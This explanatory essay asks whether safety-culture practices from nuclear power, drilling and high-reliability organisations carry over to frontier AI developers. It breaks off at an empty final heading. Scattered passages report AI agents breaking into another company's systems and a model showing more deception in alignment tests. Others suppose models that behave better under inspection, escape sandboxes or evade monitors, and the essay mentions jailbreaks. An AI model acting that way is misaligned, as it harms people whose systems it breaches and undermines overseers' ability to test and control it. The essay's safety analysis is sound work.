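# Where safety culture lessons from nuclear power and offshore drilling fail for frontier AI developers

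## What safety culture is, and what it rests on in reactors and drilling

Safety culture is the set of shared attitudes and habits that determine how much attention an organisation gives to safety when nobody is checking. Experts in nuclear power coined the term after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and the offshore drilling industry later adopted it. Both are major-hazard industries, in which one accident can kill many people or ruin a region. Many people now urge frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to build the same kind of safety culture. Whether that is good advice depends on which conditions made safety culture work on reactors and rigs, to the extent that it did, and on whether an AI developer meets them.

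### The definition

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets international safety standards for nuclear power. An IAEA expert panel, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), first used the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on Chernobyl and developed the idea further in 1988, but left its meaning open. The panel's fourth report, *Safety Culture* (1991), defined it as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that puts plant safety before everything else and ensures that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". Because attitudes cannot be seen, the panel proposed judging them by things an inspector can count or hear, such as the number of outstanding work orders, how long safety systems are out of service, and what managers say to staff who worry about a delayed restart.

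The wording has barely changed since. The 2016 version, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces in its glossary of radiation protection, replaces nuclear plant safety with "protection and safety", a change that slides by Rzentkowski (2016) trace to the agency's 2007 glossary. The definition no longer mentions a plant, which makes it easy to apply to other industries, but it still ends with the phrase about significance. People have to know how significant a safety issue is before they can give it the right amount of attention, and in 1991 the panel could assume that a reactor's engineers mostly did know.

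There is less agreement on the term than this repetition suggests. The panel itself admitted that no consensus existed, and RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, guidance from Britain's rail safety body, says that there is still no universal definition. One definition it lists is "the way we do things around here". Another, which Pidgeon proposed in 1998, describes safety culture as a shared understanding through which people make sense of hazards. By that definition, people who disagree about what the hazard is lack part of a safety culture.

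### Beyond compliance, and beyond injuries

The IAEA panel's main practical claim was that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. Suppose a technician must test a valve every week and sign a sheet. In a compliance culture, where safety means meeting written requirements and being able to show it, she tests the valve, it opens, and she signs. In a culture beyond compliance, where people look for and act on dangers the rules don't cover, she also mentions that the handle has grown stiffer since last month, and someone checks it. The foreword to the IAEA's *INSAG-15* (2002) makes the same point about management, that engineered safeguards and formal systems are essential but winning the workforce's commitment is equally important.

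Safety culture still requires staff to follow procedures. The questions that the IAEA panel suggests asking plant staff include whether they follow procedures strictly even when a quicker method exists, and whether they stop and think when something unforeseen comes up. The panel expected every organisation to respond, "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of questions for self-examination, which it did not intend as a yes-or-no checklist.

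Safety culture can aim to prevent two kinds of accident. Worker safety deals with injuries to individuals, such as a deckhand slipping on a wet stair and breaking a wrist, and the remedy is a better tread and better boots. Process safety aims to prevent large releases of energy or toxic material, such as the fire that results when a drilling crew misreads a pressure test and gas comes up the well. A company can have excellent injury figures and still be close to a blowout, because the measures that prevent falls do not control gas pressure. The usual example is the 2010 explosion at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The comparison with AI concerns only process safety.

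### High-reliability organisations and the culture ladder

At about the time of Chernobyl, researchers in California took the opposite approach and studied organisations that would have been expected to have disasters but had not. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began the work at Berkeley in the mid-1980s, and that Karl Weick soon joined them. Their first cases were the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant. Organisations that run a dangerous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents became known as high-reliability organisations.

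Rochlin later drew up criteria for calling an organisation "high-reliability". Such an organisation cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more output, and it avoids learning its main task by trial and error because it fears that the first error could end the operation. Roberts concedes that most of this research still studies organisations that the researchers already think are reliable or should be. Critics doubt whether the category is real.

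Practitioners usually quote five principles from this research. Ellis, in *Weick's understanding of mindfulness*, credits them to a 1999 paper by Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2007), Weick and Sutcliffe explain the principles through a planned burn that escaped. A crew at Cerro Grande, New Mexico, lit the 300-acre burn in May 2000 to reduce the fuel on the forest floor. The fire destroyed 235 homes and 39 laboratory buildings at Los Alamos.

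- Preoccupation with failure. People treat any lapse as a possible symptom of something worse. Four planned burns nearby had escaped in the two weeks before, and the agencies that managed the neighbouring land were nervous.
- Reluctance to simplify. People distrust neat categories and summary scores. The official in charge of the burn rated its complexity on a scale of 1, 2 and 3, which someone had posted online by mistake; the right scale ran 1, 3, 5. On the right scale the same judgements would have added up to moderate or high complexity, and he lacked the qualification to run a high-complexity burn.
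- Sensitivity to operations. Managers keep track of what is happening at the front line now. When the burn's leader asked for fresh firefighters, the dispatch office told him that it could release them only if he declared the fire an escaped one, which was exactly what he wanted them to prevent.
- Commitment to resilience. The organisation keeps reserves for recovering from errors that it did not foresee. The crew that stayed on the mountain had worked for close to thirty hours by the time relief came.
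- Deference to expertise. Decisions go to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. At three in the morning a dispatcher put off the first request for help until his supervisor came in at seven.

Many safety managers use a ladder of levels to judge how far a company has to go, which a list of principles doesn't show. The ladder began with the sociologist Ron Westrum, who sorted organisations by what they do with information. *The case for change*, a paper on the wellbeing of aviation workers, summarises his three types: pathological organisations hide information, bureaucratic ones restrain it and generative ones value it. The psychologist Patrick Hudson expanded these into five levels, which Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* (2017) lists from worst to best as pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative.

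CAUL's teaching video *Moving up the Culture Ladder* describes the lower levels of safety culture. In a pathological organisation, managers see safety as a problem that workers cause, and mainly want to avoid being caught by the regulator. Reactive organisations take safety seriously, but act only after an incident. Calculative organisations run on management systems and collect a lot of data. A compliance culture sits at this middle level. In a video for Safe Work Australia, Hudson says that collecting data is still a form of waiting, whereas proactive organisations look for the next problem before it arrives. In a generative culture, managers give the workforce much of the power they would hold at lower levels, on the grounds that workers are the experts who have to do the job safely.

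Placing a real company on the ladder is harder than describing the levels. In *Safety Culture Stories*, Hudson and Hudson (2021) call the usual method, the staff survey, ad hoc and self-fulfilling. They want assessors to look at what an organisation does as well as what it says.

### Five supports

Five things support safety culture in reactors and, less firmly, on drilling rigs: a process model, a plant that changes slowly, a record of failures, limits on the effects of competition, and agreement on the hazard. The IAEA panel wrote its 1991 report for an industry that largely had them. The report mentions most of them as things a well-run plant uses, but does not present them as preconditions.

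A process model is a tested description, usually based on physics, that predicts how a system behaves and at what point it fails. The IAEA panel tells workers to ask before any safety-related task what can go wrong and what the consequences could be. Reactor operators can answer many of these questions using nuclear physics and the physics of heat and water. They practise on simulators and consult probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how likely each chain of faults is to end in an accident. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) reports that US reactor designs must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years, a requirement that makes sense only where that frequency can be calculated. Drillers have good physics too, but they cannot see the rock, and they learn much about its pressure only by drilling into it.

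Safety culture does not require a complete model of the system. Weick says that the people who run high-reliability organisations understand their own systems incompletely, and that the best of these organisations know they have not worked out every way to fail. It is harder to say how much understanding can be missing before people with a questioning attitude have nothing to base their questions on, and much of the disagreement about AI depends on the answer.

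A model of a plant's hazards stays accurate longer when the plant changes slowly. A reactor runs for decades on largely the same design, and its operators practise management of change, which means reviewing any alteration to a plant or procedure for new hazards before it takes effect. The IAEA panel asks for an independent examination of any plant modification with safety implications. A rig's main equipment also changes slowly, but each well is new, and crews revise the drilling plan as they go.

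Reactors have had few serious accidents, so the industry's record of failures consists mostly of precursors, which are events that did little or no harm but completed some of the steps to a serious accident. The IAEA panel wants staff to help analyse every significant event on their site, and it praises plants where people report even errors with no apparent consequences. In drilling, the most important precursor is an unwanted flow of gas or oil into the well, which happens often enough for crews to keep statistics on it. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a forum post by a writer who spent some hours looking for lessons in this research, points out that nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and hospitals repeat roughly the same tasks, and that an accident is likely to follow quickly when they get one wrong. The writer doubts that research companies get such feedback.

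The IAEA panel says that a plant should not tie rewards to output alone, and that officials who regulate the economics of nuclear power should remember that purely economic decisions can harm reactor safety. Many nuclear operators have sold power as local monopolies, at prices approved by a regulator. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Offshore drilling has weaker limits on commercial pressure. Oil companies commonly hire rigs by the day, so everybody on board knows that taking extra time for safety costs money.

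The last support of safety culture is a hazard theory, an agreed account of what can go wrong, how it would happen, and which signs come first. At a reactor, the owner, operators, regulator and neighbours all fear an overheated core and a release of radioactive material. Roberts reports Paul Schulman and Emery Roe's view that public dread and regulation do much to shape how organisations manage reliability, and that most research has studied events that must not happen, such as a radioactive release. On a rig, everyone agrees that a blowout is the event to fear, but several companies share the work, and each may see only some of the steps that lead to one.

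### What a frontier AI developer does

A frontier AI developer makes programs called models. A model is a very large neural network whose behaviour depends on billions or more adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers over weeks or months so that the model gets better at predicting text, and then at tasks that people or other programs score. Engineers choose the data, the scoring and the procedure, but they do not write the model's behaviour line by line, and they discover much of what it can do only after training.

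Testing is therefore partly exploratory. Developers and outside specialists run evaluations, which are sets of tasks that measure what a model can do, and red-team the model by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Both methods examine the model's outputs. Wasil and colleagues note that this evidence is more convincing when the inputs are more numerous, more varied and closer to those of real use.

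The company then releases the model, which its staff may already have been using, through a chat application or an interface that other firms build into their products. Some companies publish the model's weights, after which nobody can recall it. After release, the company uses automated filters and human reviewers to look for misuse and unexpected behaviour, and it adjusts the safeguards. By then it is usually training a successor.

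A developer writes and publishes its rules for handling severe risks in a safety framework. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Details differ and companies revise them, but a typical framework names a few severe dangers, such as help with making biological weapons or attacking computer systems. For each danger, it sets a threshold, usually a capability of the model, and describes the safeguards that should be in place once a model reaches it. The company usually judges for itself whether a model has reached a threshold.

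Reactor designers have to meet a limit on how often an accident may happen, whereas AI frameworks typically set a level of model capability above which stronger protections apply. Wasil and colleagues would like AI rules to move towards the nuclear approach. In their example, a regulator might require a developer to show that its practices keep certain risks from AI-enabled biological weapons below an illustrative threshold of 1 in 100,000.

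A nuclear plant's written procedures are its closest equivalent to an AI developer's safety framework, which tells staff which dangers to test for and what to do about them. The IAEA panel's point about procedures applies to frameworks too, because people can do everything the document requires and still miss a danger it doesn't cover.

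## The case for borrowing from nuclear power and offshore drilling

Most people who want AI developers to copy nuclear power and offshore drilling think that the companies are alike, not that a language model bears a close resemblance to a reactor or an oil well. Any organisation that builds something dangerous in a hurry can find reasons to dismiss a warning, and a few industries have spent decades learning to do this less often.

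### Achiam's specifications

Joshua Achiam argued for borrowing while he worked at OpenAI, first as a safety researcher and later as head of mission alignment. His home page, *Just Josh*, lists a degree in aerospace engineering and an interest in systems safety. In July 2026 he announced that he was leaving OpenAI after nearly nine years (吕, 2026, *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*).

In 2021 Achiam called it a grave mistake to reject the safety practice of other fields. In 2022 he asked more specifically for long written specifications with error tolerances. An aerospace specification states what a part has to do and how much deviation is allowed. A bracket, for example, must hold a certain load at a certain temperature, and its holes must be within a fraction of a millimetre of their positions in the drawing. A part outside these limits fails inspection without any argument about whether it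 is dangerous.

A specification for an AI model might set a limit on how often the model may do something its user did not authorise, whereas a capability threshold does not commit a company to any failure rate. Suppose a developer allows this in at most one task out of 10,000. To be 95 per cent confident that the model meets the limit, testers would have to watch about 30,000 independent tasks without a single unauthorised action, and those tasks would have to resemble the ones customers later set.

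Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, disputed Achiam's view in a reply. Asking for specifications is a demanding form of borrowing because developers have to adopt the engineers' documents as well as their attitude, and somebody has to know enough about the system to choose the tolerances.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson reached a similar view after years of writing OpenAI's safety documents. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. *The Atlantic* published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" on 3 October 2026, the week he resigned.

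Robinson mainly criticizes OpenAI's practice of iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He calls this trial and error and says that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He said in a radio interview, transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), that the approach worked well for chatbots. But OpenAI now builds agents, models that take actions on computers, and in July 2026 some of its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

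Rochlin's criteria for a high-reliability organisation rule out learning by trial and error. Robinson wants "something much closer to perfection the first time". Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes him as writing that AI companies "don't know how" to achieve this, but that "other people do".

He also has in mind the people who run nuclear power plants and busy airports. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes his description of their "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". In the radio interview, he imagined an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. The passengers are still safe because the airport has fail-safes for human mistakes. In a passage that appears in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI employee says company’s safety culture is broken*,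 he writes that AI labs have "far less redundancy and rigor" than this, even though an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single meltdown.

Layers of protection help because several rare failures seldom happen at once. A reactor keeps its radioactive material inside metal fuel cladding, a steel vessel and a containment building. If each barrier failed once in a hundred emergencies, independently of the others, all three would fail together once in a million. If one cause could defeat all three, they might fail together as often as once in a hundred. Nuclear engineers therefore search for common causes, such as a flood that knocks out both the main power supply and the backup.

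An AI developer can also add layers of protection by training a model to behave well, filtering its output, testing it in a sealed environment called a sandbox, and monitoring what it does. But a very capable model may itself be a common cause of failure, since the skill that gets it past one layer might get it past the next. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study how to assure critical systems, would guard AI components with simpler, conventional ones that engineers can check thoroughly. Robinson asked in the interview what happens if an AI is better at getting out of the sandbox than people are at keeping it in, and answered that people would then have to rely on it wanting to do the right thing.

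Robinson therefore calls for more than borrowing. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes the two changes he considers urgent: AI companies should rely more on the safety expertise of other fields, and before they build significantly more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking. Nuclear engineers can advise on redundancy and planning, but they have no experience with a machine that might notice an inspection and behave better until the inspector leaves. Robinson fears that AI models are learning to do this.

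OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. Its spokesperson also listed tighter security in testing environments, more work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. Some evidence supports the company's reply. On 28 September, days before the essay appeared, it cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had performed poorly in alignment tests and shown higher levels of deception. That decision is unlikely in a company that cared only about launches. Still, the reply is mostly about controls, whereas Robinson complains about habits, in particular "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise.

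OpenAI's own management had said something similar about the pace of work. In July the chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote to staff that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and had bigger problems coordinating safety work than ever, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Chen responded by putting the safety teams under a vice-president who also runs research, so that they would influence decisions earlier. Complaints about OpenAI's culture predate the recent incidents with agents. Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024 and said that it had put "shiny products" ahead of safety, according to Goldman and Kahn's *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024).

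All of this testimony comes from one company. Robinson, who acknowledges hiring a public relations firm, can speak with authority about how OpenAI works. But he does not compare OpenAI's culture with a nuclear plant's, and his account cannot show that nuclear habits would have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

### The argument in research

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, had made the case in more general terms in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). He starts from the fact that a human organisation deploys every AI system. He argues that when the stakes are high, the people and the AI together have to function as a high-reliability organisation, so a good model is not enough if the organisation using it is careless.

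Dietterich illustrates this with face recognition. South Wales Police had tried it at 15 public events, and about nine in ten of its alerts were false. Dietterich thinks a police force could still use such a tool reliably if officers checked every alert and looked for odd patterns among them. But an officer alone in a confrontation has no chance to check alerts if the same tool runs on a body camera. He concludes that AI systems should help watch for anomalies and near misses, including in the human team's behaviour, and that nobody should deploy AI in a high-risk setting if the organisation around it is unreliable.

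Dietterich was mainly concerned with organisations that use AI. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside consider those that develop it. They name organisational risk as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, competitive races and AI systems that escape human control. They argue that a developer could cause a disaster even without enemies or rivals, much as NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

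One of their examples is a small accident at OpenAI in 2019. Researchers were using human ratings to tune a language model, GPT-2, when a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, so the model was rewarded most for the text that raters liked least. The raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write it. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. In its account of the bug, OpenAI suggests a remedy from car manufacturing, the Andon cord, which any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line.

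This small accident is better evidence for borrowing than most of the grander comparisons, because preventing it required no theory of neural networks. The raters could see that the text was getting worse, but they had no way to stop the process. Factories had solved that problem decades earlier by giving workers a cord to stop the production line. The accident is also an easy case, because the failure was obvious to anyone who looked.

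Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that AI developers encourage a questioning attitude, release models in stages, set up internal audit teams and use several overlapping defences. They admit that AI lacks the well-established theory behind rockets and reactors, and they see this as a reason for AI developers to be more careful than nuclear operators. Critics can reply that nuclear operators' safety practices depend on that theory.

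### Letting outsiders judge the culture

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed requiring AI developers to pass independent assessments of their safety culture, similar to those at nuclear sites. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects a third party to assess a plant's safety culture when the plant's performance has fallen far enough. Assessors usually survey staff, interview people at several levels, sit in on meetings, and review the problems that workers have reported and what managers did about them.

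Miles Brundage and colleagues made a broader proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). Outside auditors would have access to a developer's private information, and they would grade its culture as well as examine its models. Their audits would cover models used only by the company's own staff and how managers make decisions about safety. With that access, auditors could check whether Robinson's or OpenAI's account is more accurate, which the public cannot do.

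Robinson thinks stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside the companies, Voice of Sikkim reports. He told his radio interviewer that government could make redundancy an expectation. Some advocates want an AI equivalent of INPO, the nuclear operators' own inspectorate. At the White House on 29 September, executives of leading AI companies committed to internal controls and outside review, but Japan Today describes these measures as self-regulation in place of government rules.

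An assessor needs to know what a good safety culture looks like, and in the nuclear industry the examples are plants that have run well for a long time. No frontier AI developer has a comparable record, so the first grades would mostly measure how closely a developer resembles a nuclear plant. It is disputed whether that resemblance makes an AI developer safer.

### The argument step by step

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common, and a review by Hatz covers 43 works. They serve different purposes, though. A writer who compares AI to nuclear weapons usually wants a treaty or an international inspectorate, and could be wrong about that without weakening the case for safety culture. The case for safety culture needs only this:

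1. Accidents come from organisations as much as from machines.
2. Organisations fail in similar ways, whatever machine they run.
3. So the organisational lessons carry over, even if the engineering does not.

The case for borrowing also assumes that the lessons work in the industries they come from. Sceptics dispute this because they think safety culture is overrated even in nuclear power and drilling. If reactors are safe mainly because of thick containment and strict regulators, an AI developer would gain little by copying the attitudes of reactor staff. These sceptics also question how much organisations cause accidents, since an investigator who looks for a bad culture after a disaster will usually find one.

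Other critics accept that organisations cause accidents but deny that they all fail in similar ways. When a drilling crew misreads a pressure test, there was a correct reading to find. An AI team without a process model may face test results that nobody knows how to interpret, and a questioning attitude won't be enough to interpret them. People in an AI company may also disagree about what the hazard is, so two people who are both alert to danger may look for it in different places.

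The speed at which AI models change is an objection to the claim that developers should borrow safety practices from nuclear power and offshore drilling. Even if management of change is an excellent practice, it may be of little use to a company that finishes a new model before reviewers have finished with the old one. The claim is also hard to check, because without accident statistics a developer that adopts a nuclear practice may not be able to tell whether it has helped.

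Competition is a different problem. A utility with a local monopoly can shut down a reactor for a week without losing its customers to a rival. An AI developer could accept every step of the argument and still decide against pausing for a week, for fear of losing customers to its competitors.

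## The case that the practices do not carry over but the standard of proof does

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (February 2026), Steven Byrnes agrees with Achiam more than the title suggests. High-reliability engineering is how engineers build things that have to work the first time. Byrnes thinks it is necessary for safely building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. But he doubts anybody knows how to apply it to AGI, because engineers need to know exactly what a machine should do, and companies want AGI for work that nobody can describe in advance.

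### What the engineers know before they build

From 2015 to 2021 Byrnes was a physicist at an engineering research firm. His colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He writes as a close observer of this work, since he worked mostly on early designs for other projects and says he isn't really an expert.

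His colleagues began with a known task. A sensor had to report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, with no more than a stated amount of noise and drift. They also knew what temperatures, vibrations and loads the device would face, and which adversaries, if any, might tamper with it.

Then they built a process model that linked the tolerance of each component to the performance of the whole device. The model included how often parts fail and what happens when they do, so engineers could work out where they needed spares, safety margins or regular inspections.

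Their tests checked the model as well as the device. Engineers shook the device, froze it, heated it and spun it in a centrifuge, then compared the measurements with the model's predictions. If a metal housing passes the shaking test but bends twice as far as predicted, the engineers know that their model leaves something out, and the omission might matter in conditions they cannot reproduce.

Engineers normally don't trust a sensor like the Parker Solar Probe's until it has been through a realistic full-scale test. The Parker team couldn't run one because no laboratory can reproduce the conditions in the sun's corona, but the sensor worked anyway. A good enough understanding of a device can therefore replace a full-scale test, and Byrnes would like the same to be true of AI.

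His description also covers safety culture, including the study of near misses. These habits help engineers apply their understanding of the device but can't replace it.

### An AI that does what nobody has specified

Byrnes asks how this would work for an AGI that a company wants to use to make $250 billion. Jeff Bezos made about that much by founding Amazon, so the obvious plan is to have the AGI found and run an innovative company by itself. An engineer would first ask what the AGI should be doing at each moment. Nobody knows, which is why the AGI would be worth so much. In 1994 nobody could have given Bezos instructions for running a cloud computing business, because he and his employees had not yet invented it.

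The other requirements are not met either. The AGI would work in a world that its own inventions and those of other AGIs might have greatly changed. It would judge success by instincts that a person might need years to acquire, and it would make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to check. Without a known task or environment, engineers cannot build a predictive model, so their tests have no predictions to check.

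This can seem wrong to people who work on today's chatbots. A commenter who broadly agrees with Byrnes points out that AI companies already write very long specifications for how a model should respond to requests for medical advice or a bioweapon, and that these documents grow as models improve. People who trust current trends more than abstract arguments may expect the specifications to keep growing.

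Byrnes thinks AI developers still need to meet the engineers' standard. He argues that the first time AGIs spread around the world with a chance to entrench their own power, they will have to make decisions that people are happy with, and there will be no second attempt. He calls the engineers' practices "the bare minimum" for getting a new system to work in a very new situation. A specification for an AGI would presumably describe its motives or disposition instead of its actions. He admits he doesn't know how to write one or how to test an AGI against it, and he thinks existing AI companies lack the ability, the culture, the time and generally even the desire to do such work.

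He separates the engineers' methods from their standard of proof, which requires a strong reason to believe, before the system runs, that it will work in conditions nobody could test. The methods may need replacing, but the standard applies wherever a failure would be irreversible. Someone who thinks people could always switch off a misbehaving AI and try again has much less reason to accept that standard.

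### Forbidden behaviour and gradual trials

Nobody gave the real Bezos a specification either, but he did have to obey the law, so perhaps developers need to specify only what an AI must not do. Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably obey even "don't break the law". A clever AI that follows only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is. If the AI follows the spirit, the list could be one item, "Don't do bad things", and expanding it to 300 pages would make the problem no easier.

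This reply succeeds against prohibitions addressed to the AI itself, but another commenter suggests looking at the larger system, using methods that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed for industrial accidents. Engineers list the outcomes they want to avoid and the states of the system in which those outcomes become possible. If lightning must not strike a device, for instance, they design the system so that the device is never outside in a thunderstorm. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, came to a similar view after a workshop on Leveson's methods. He argues that AI is one component of a system, and that people should build safe systems around it instead of waiting for the AI to become safe (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

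A switch that cuts the power to a data centre fits this approach, but it is hard to know when to use it. A thunderstorm is easy to see, whereas an AI that is preparing to evade its monitors may look much like one that isn't.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, go further and reject the belief that AI is too novel for established safety science. They argue that accidents come from interactions among people, organisations and machines, and can happen even when every component meets its specification. One of their examples is an algorithm that chose which patients in the United States should get extra care, using the cost of their past treatment to measure how sick they were. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. The developers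 could have avoided the mistake by asking what the costs measured, without understanding how the algorithm worked internally.

Kroll and colleagues are persuasive about systems that organisations already use, but they decline to consider the hypothetical future AI that worries Byrnes, so their examples do not rebut his argument. One example even supports it. Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and told regulators that the subsystem's good record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety. The subsystem worked differently on the airliner in ways Boeing had not explained to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Aircraft engineers understand their machines far better than AI developers understand theirs, yet evidence from one setting still misled people about another.

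Byrnes argues that developers cannot rely on trial and error as AI gradually improves, because of distribution shift, the difference between the conditions in which a system was tested and those in which people use it. Trial and error works if the trials are harmless and closely resemble real use, but a test in a sealed environment does not resemble a world containing millions of AGIs that learn for the equivalent of centuries and invent new technologies. He compares gradual improvement to checking whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere by first exploding one with a tenth of the yield, then one with a fifth, even though each success would provide little evidence about the next bomb.

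The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. A small bomb that fails to ignite the air gives no warning about a larger one, but less capable AI models do misbehave in ways developers can study, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Gradual release therefore produces precursors, which are useful as long as later failures resemble earlier ones, but Byrnes expects the worst failures to be of a new kind.

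### Reliability on narrow tasks

Another commenter thinks Byrnes has set the wrong goal. Car engineers can make brakes work without first solving every problem that cars cause for society. Similarly, AI developers could aim for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting certain kinds of hack 99.99 per cent of the time. That would not make a world full of AI agents safe, but it might be a large part of the solution.

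Byrnes replies that this is like having a great plan for a car that will only ever drive at walking pace on a warm, dry indoor track. The same car might fail every time at high speed in cold rain. He distinguishes reliability (doing a particular thing well in a particular situation) from robustness (continuing to do it when the situation changes). He accepts that developers can make language models reliable. As evidence that the models aren't robust, he notes that despite years of work, nobody has built one that users can't jailbreak (trick into ignoring its restrictions).

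Even on the indoor track, a 99.99 per cent success rate is less impressive than it sounds. If an agent succeeds at each step at that rate and failures are independent, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of completing 10,000 steps without a failure. A commenter who worked on large computing systems adds that beyond about 99.9 per cent each further gain becomes far more expensive, because engineers have to leave out features, make changes more slowly and watch the system more closely.

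Another commenter argues that if 99.9 per cent of the AIs in a data centre behave well, the problem becomes one of building a reliable institution from unreliable members, which people know something about. As with a reactor's barriers, this works only if the failures are independent. Copies of one model have the same training and probably the same weaknesses, so an input that misleads one may mislead them all.

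The commenters' case is stronger when a company can keep the AI's task narrow. One of them suggests AI that proves mathematical theorems, since people can verify a proof without trusting the AI that produced it. The company would still have to keep the AI inside its computer, and high-reliability engineering would be valuable for that. This argument covers a useful class of AI, but not an AI that founds companies autonomously, which Byrnes thinks businesses have an enormous incentive to build.

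### Manheim's obstacles

Byrnes focuses on what developers don't know. David Manheim wants AI to have a safety culture and thinks other safety measures turn into box-ticking without one. In 2023, he published a list of obstacles to such a culture.

- Safety culture usually requires people to agree about the risks, and in AI they generally don't.
- People pay more attention to dangers they meet at work or that have hurt them personally. Most AI risks are rare, lie in the future, or fall on people outside the company.
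- Most safety cultures depend on routines, such as checklists and drills, that deal with present dangers. Few AI risks lend themselves to a checklist, so developers need some other way to reinforce the culture.
- Cultures are hard to change once they have formed. AI took its habits from universities, where few researchers consider the risks of their work and openness is the norm, and from start-ups, which like to "move fast and break things".
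- AI companies do not put safety ahead of profit. Manheim contrasts them with airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals, where he says everything stops if there is a safety problem.
- AI companies don't hire people who care about safety culture, and managers cannot create one with a staff who don't.

Some items on the list would be harder to fix than others. A company can change whom it hires within a year or two, but managers cannot make a rare danger common enough for staff to learn from it. Some of the list is also out of date. AI agents have now broken into real companies, so the danger is no longer entirely in the future, and OpenAI has cancelled a release over poor results in alignment tests. The contrast with other industries gives those industries too much credit, because hospitals do not stop every time a patient comes to harm.

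Manheim suggests that developers replace routine with a deliberate search for future risks, using risk analysis, red-teaming and audits. He expects audits to work best where people already care about safety. Until people at a company do, an audit might at least make it widely known that the company is unsafe.

### Running a machine or designing one

Raymond Arnold, a forum writer, spent about ten hours reading about high-reliability organisations, hoping to find advice for companies that might one day run dangerous AI models. He doubts that research companies get quick feedback. For instance, a researcher who chooses a bad training method may not find out for months, and perhaps only after others have copied it.

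He found that some of the five principles transfer better than others. Tracking failures and learning from them makes sense in a laboratory. Deference to expertise is harder to apply, because the people who know most about building AI may not be good at imagining how it could go wrong. A commenter adds that aviation accidents often stem from too much deference, as when a captain makes a mistake and the crew are too timid to mention it.

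Arnold looked to hospitals to see whether an industry can import these practices at all. Genesis Health System, which runs five hospitals in Iowa, reported that its serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. Arnold found this encouraging but hard to believe. The hospitals counted departures from the standard of care that caused more than minor temporary harm, so the figure means little unless that standard stayed the same. The commenter on aviation suspects that hospitals have nearly eliminated a few easily counted errors while their overall error rate remains high. Even if the improvement was real, it took nine years in a field where everyone agrees that care should not kill patients.

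Arnold had been looking at how people operate aircraft, but he suspected that designing them was closer to AI research. Designers do something different each time, and their aircraft mostly work. He didn't know where to read about it, though. A reader of one of his later posts suggested looking at the designers of computer chips and self-driving cars, for whom a single bad failure can waste billions of dollars. Their companies often have a separate testing team, sometimes larger than the design team, and reward it for finding important bugs. A company may at first limit a self-driving car to certain districts and weather, then widen the limits as evidence accumulates.

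Design is the better comparison, but Byrnes's example applies there too, because his colleagues were designers. They could build a new device that worked the first time because they had models of heat and vibration that applied to devices nobody had built yet. AI developers could set up a separate testing team tomorrow, but the testers would have no equivalent models for judging which results ought to worry them.

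### Normalisation of deviance

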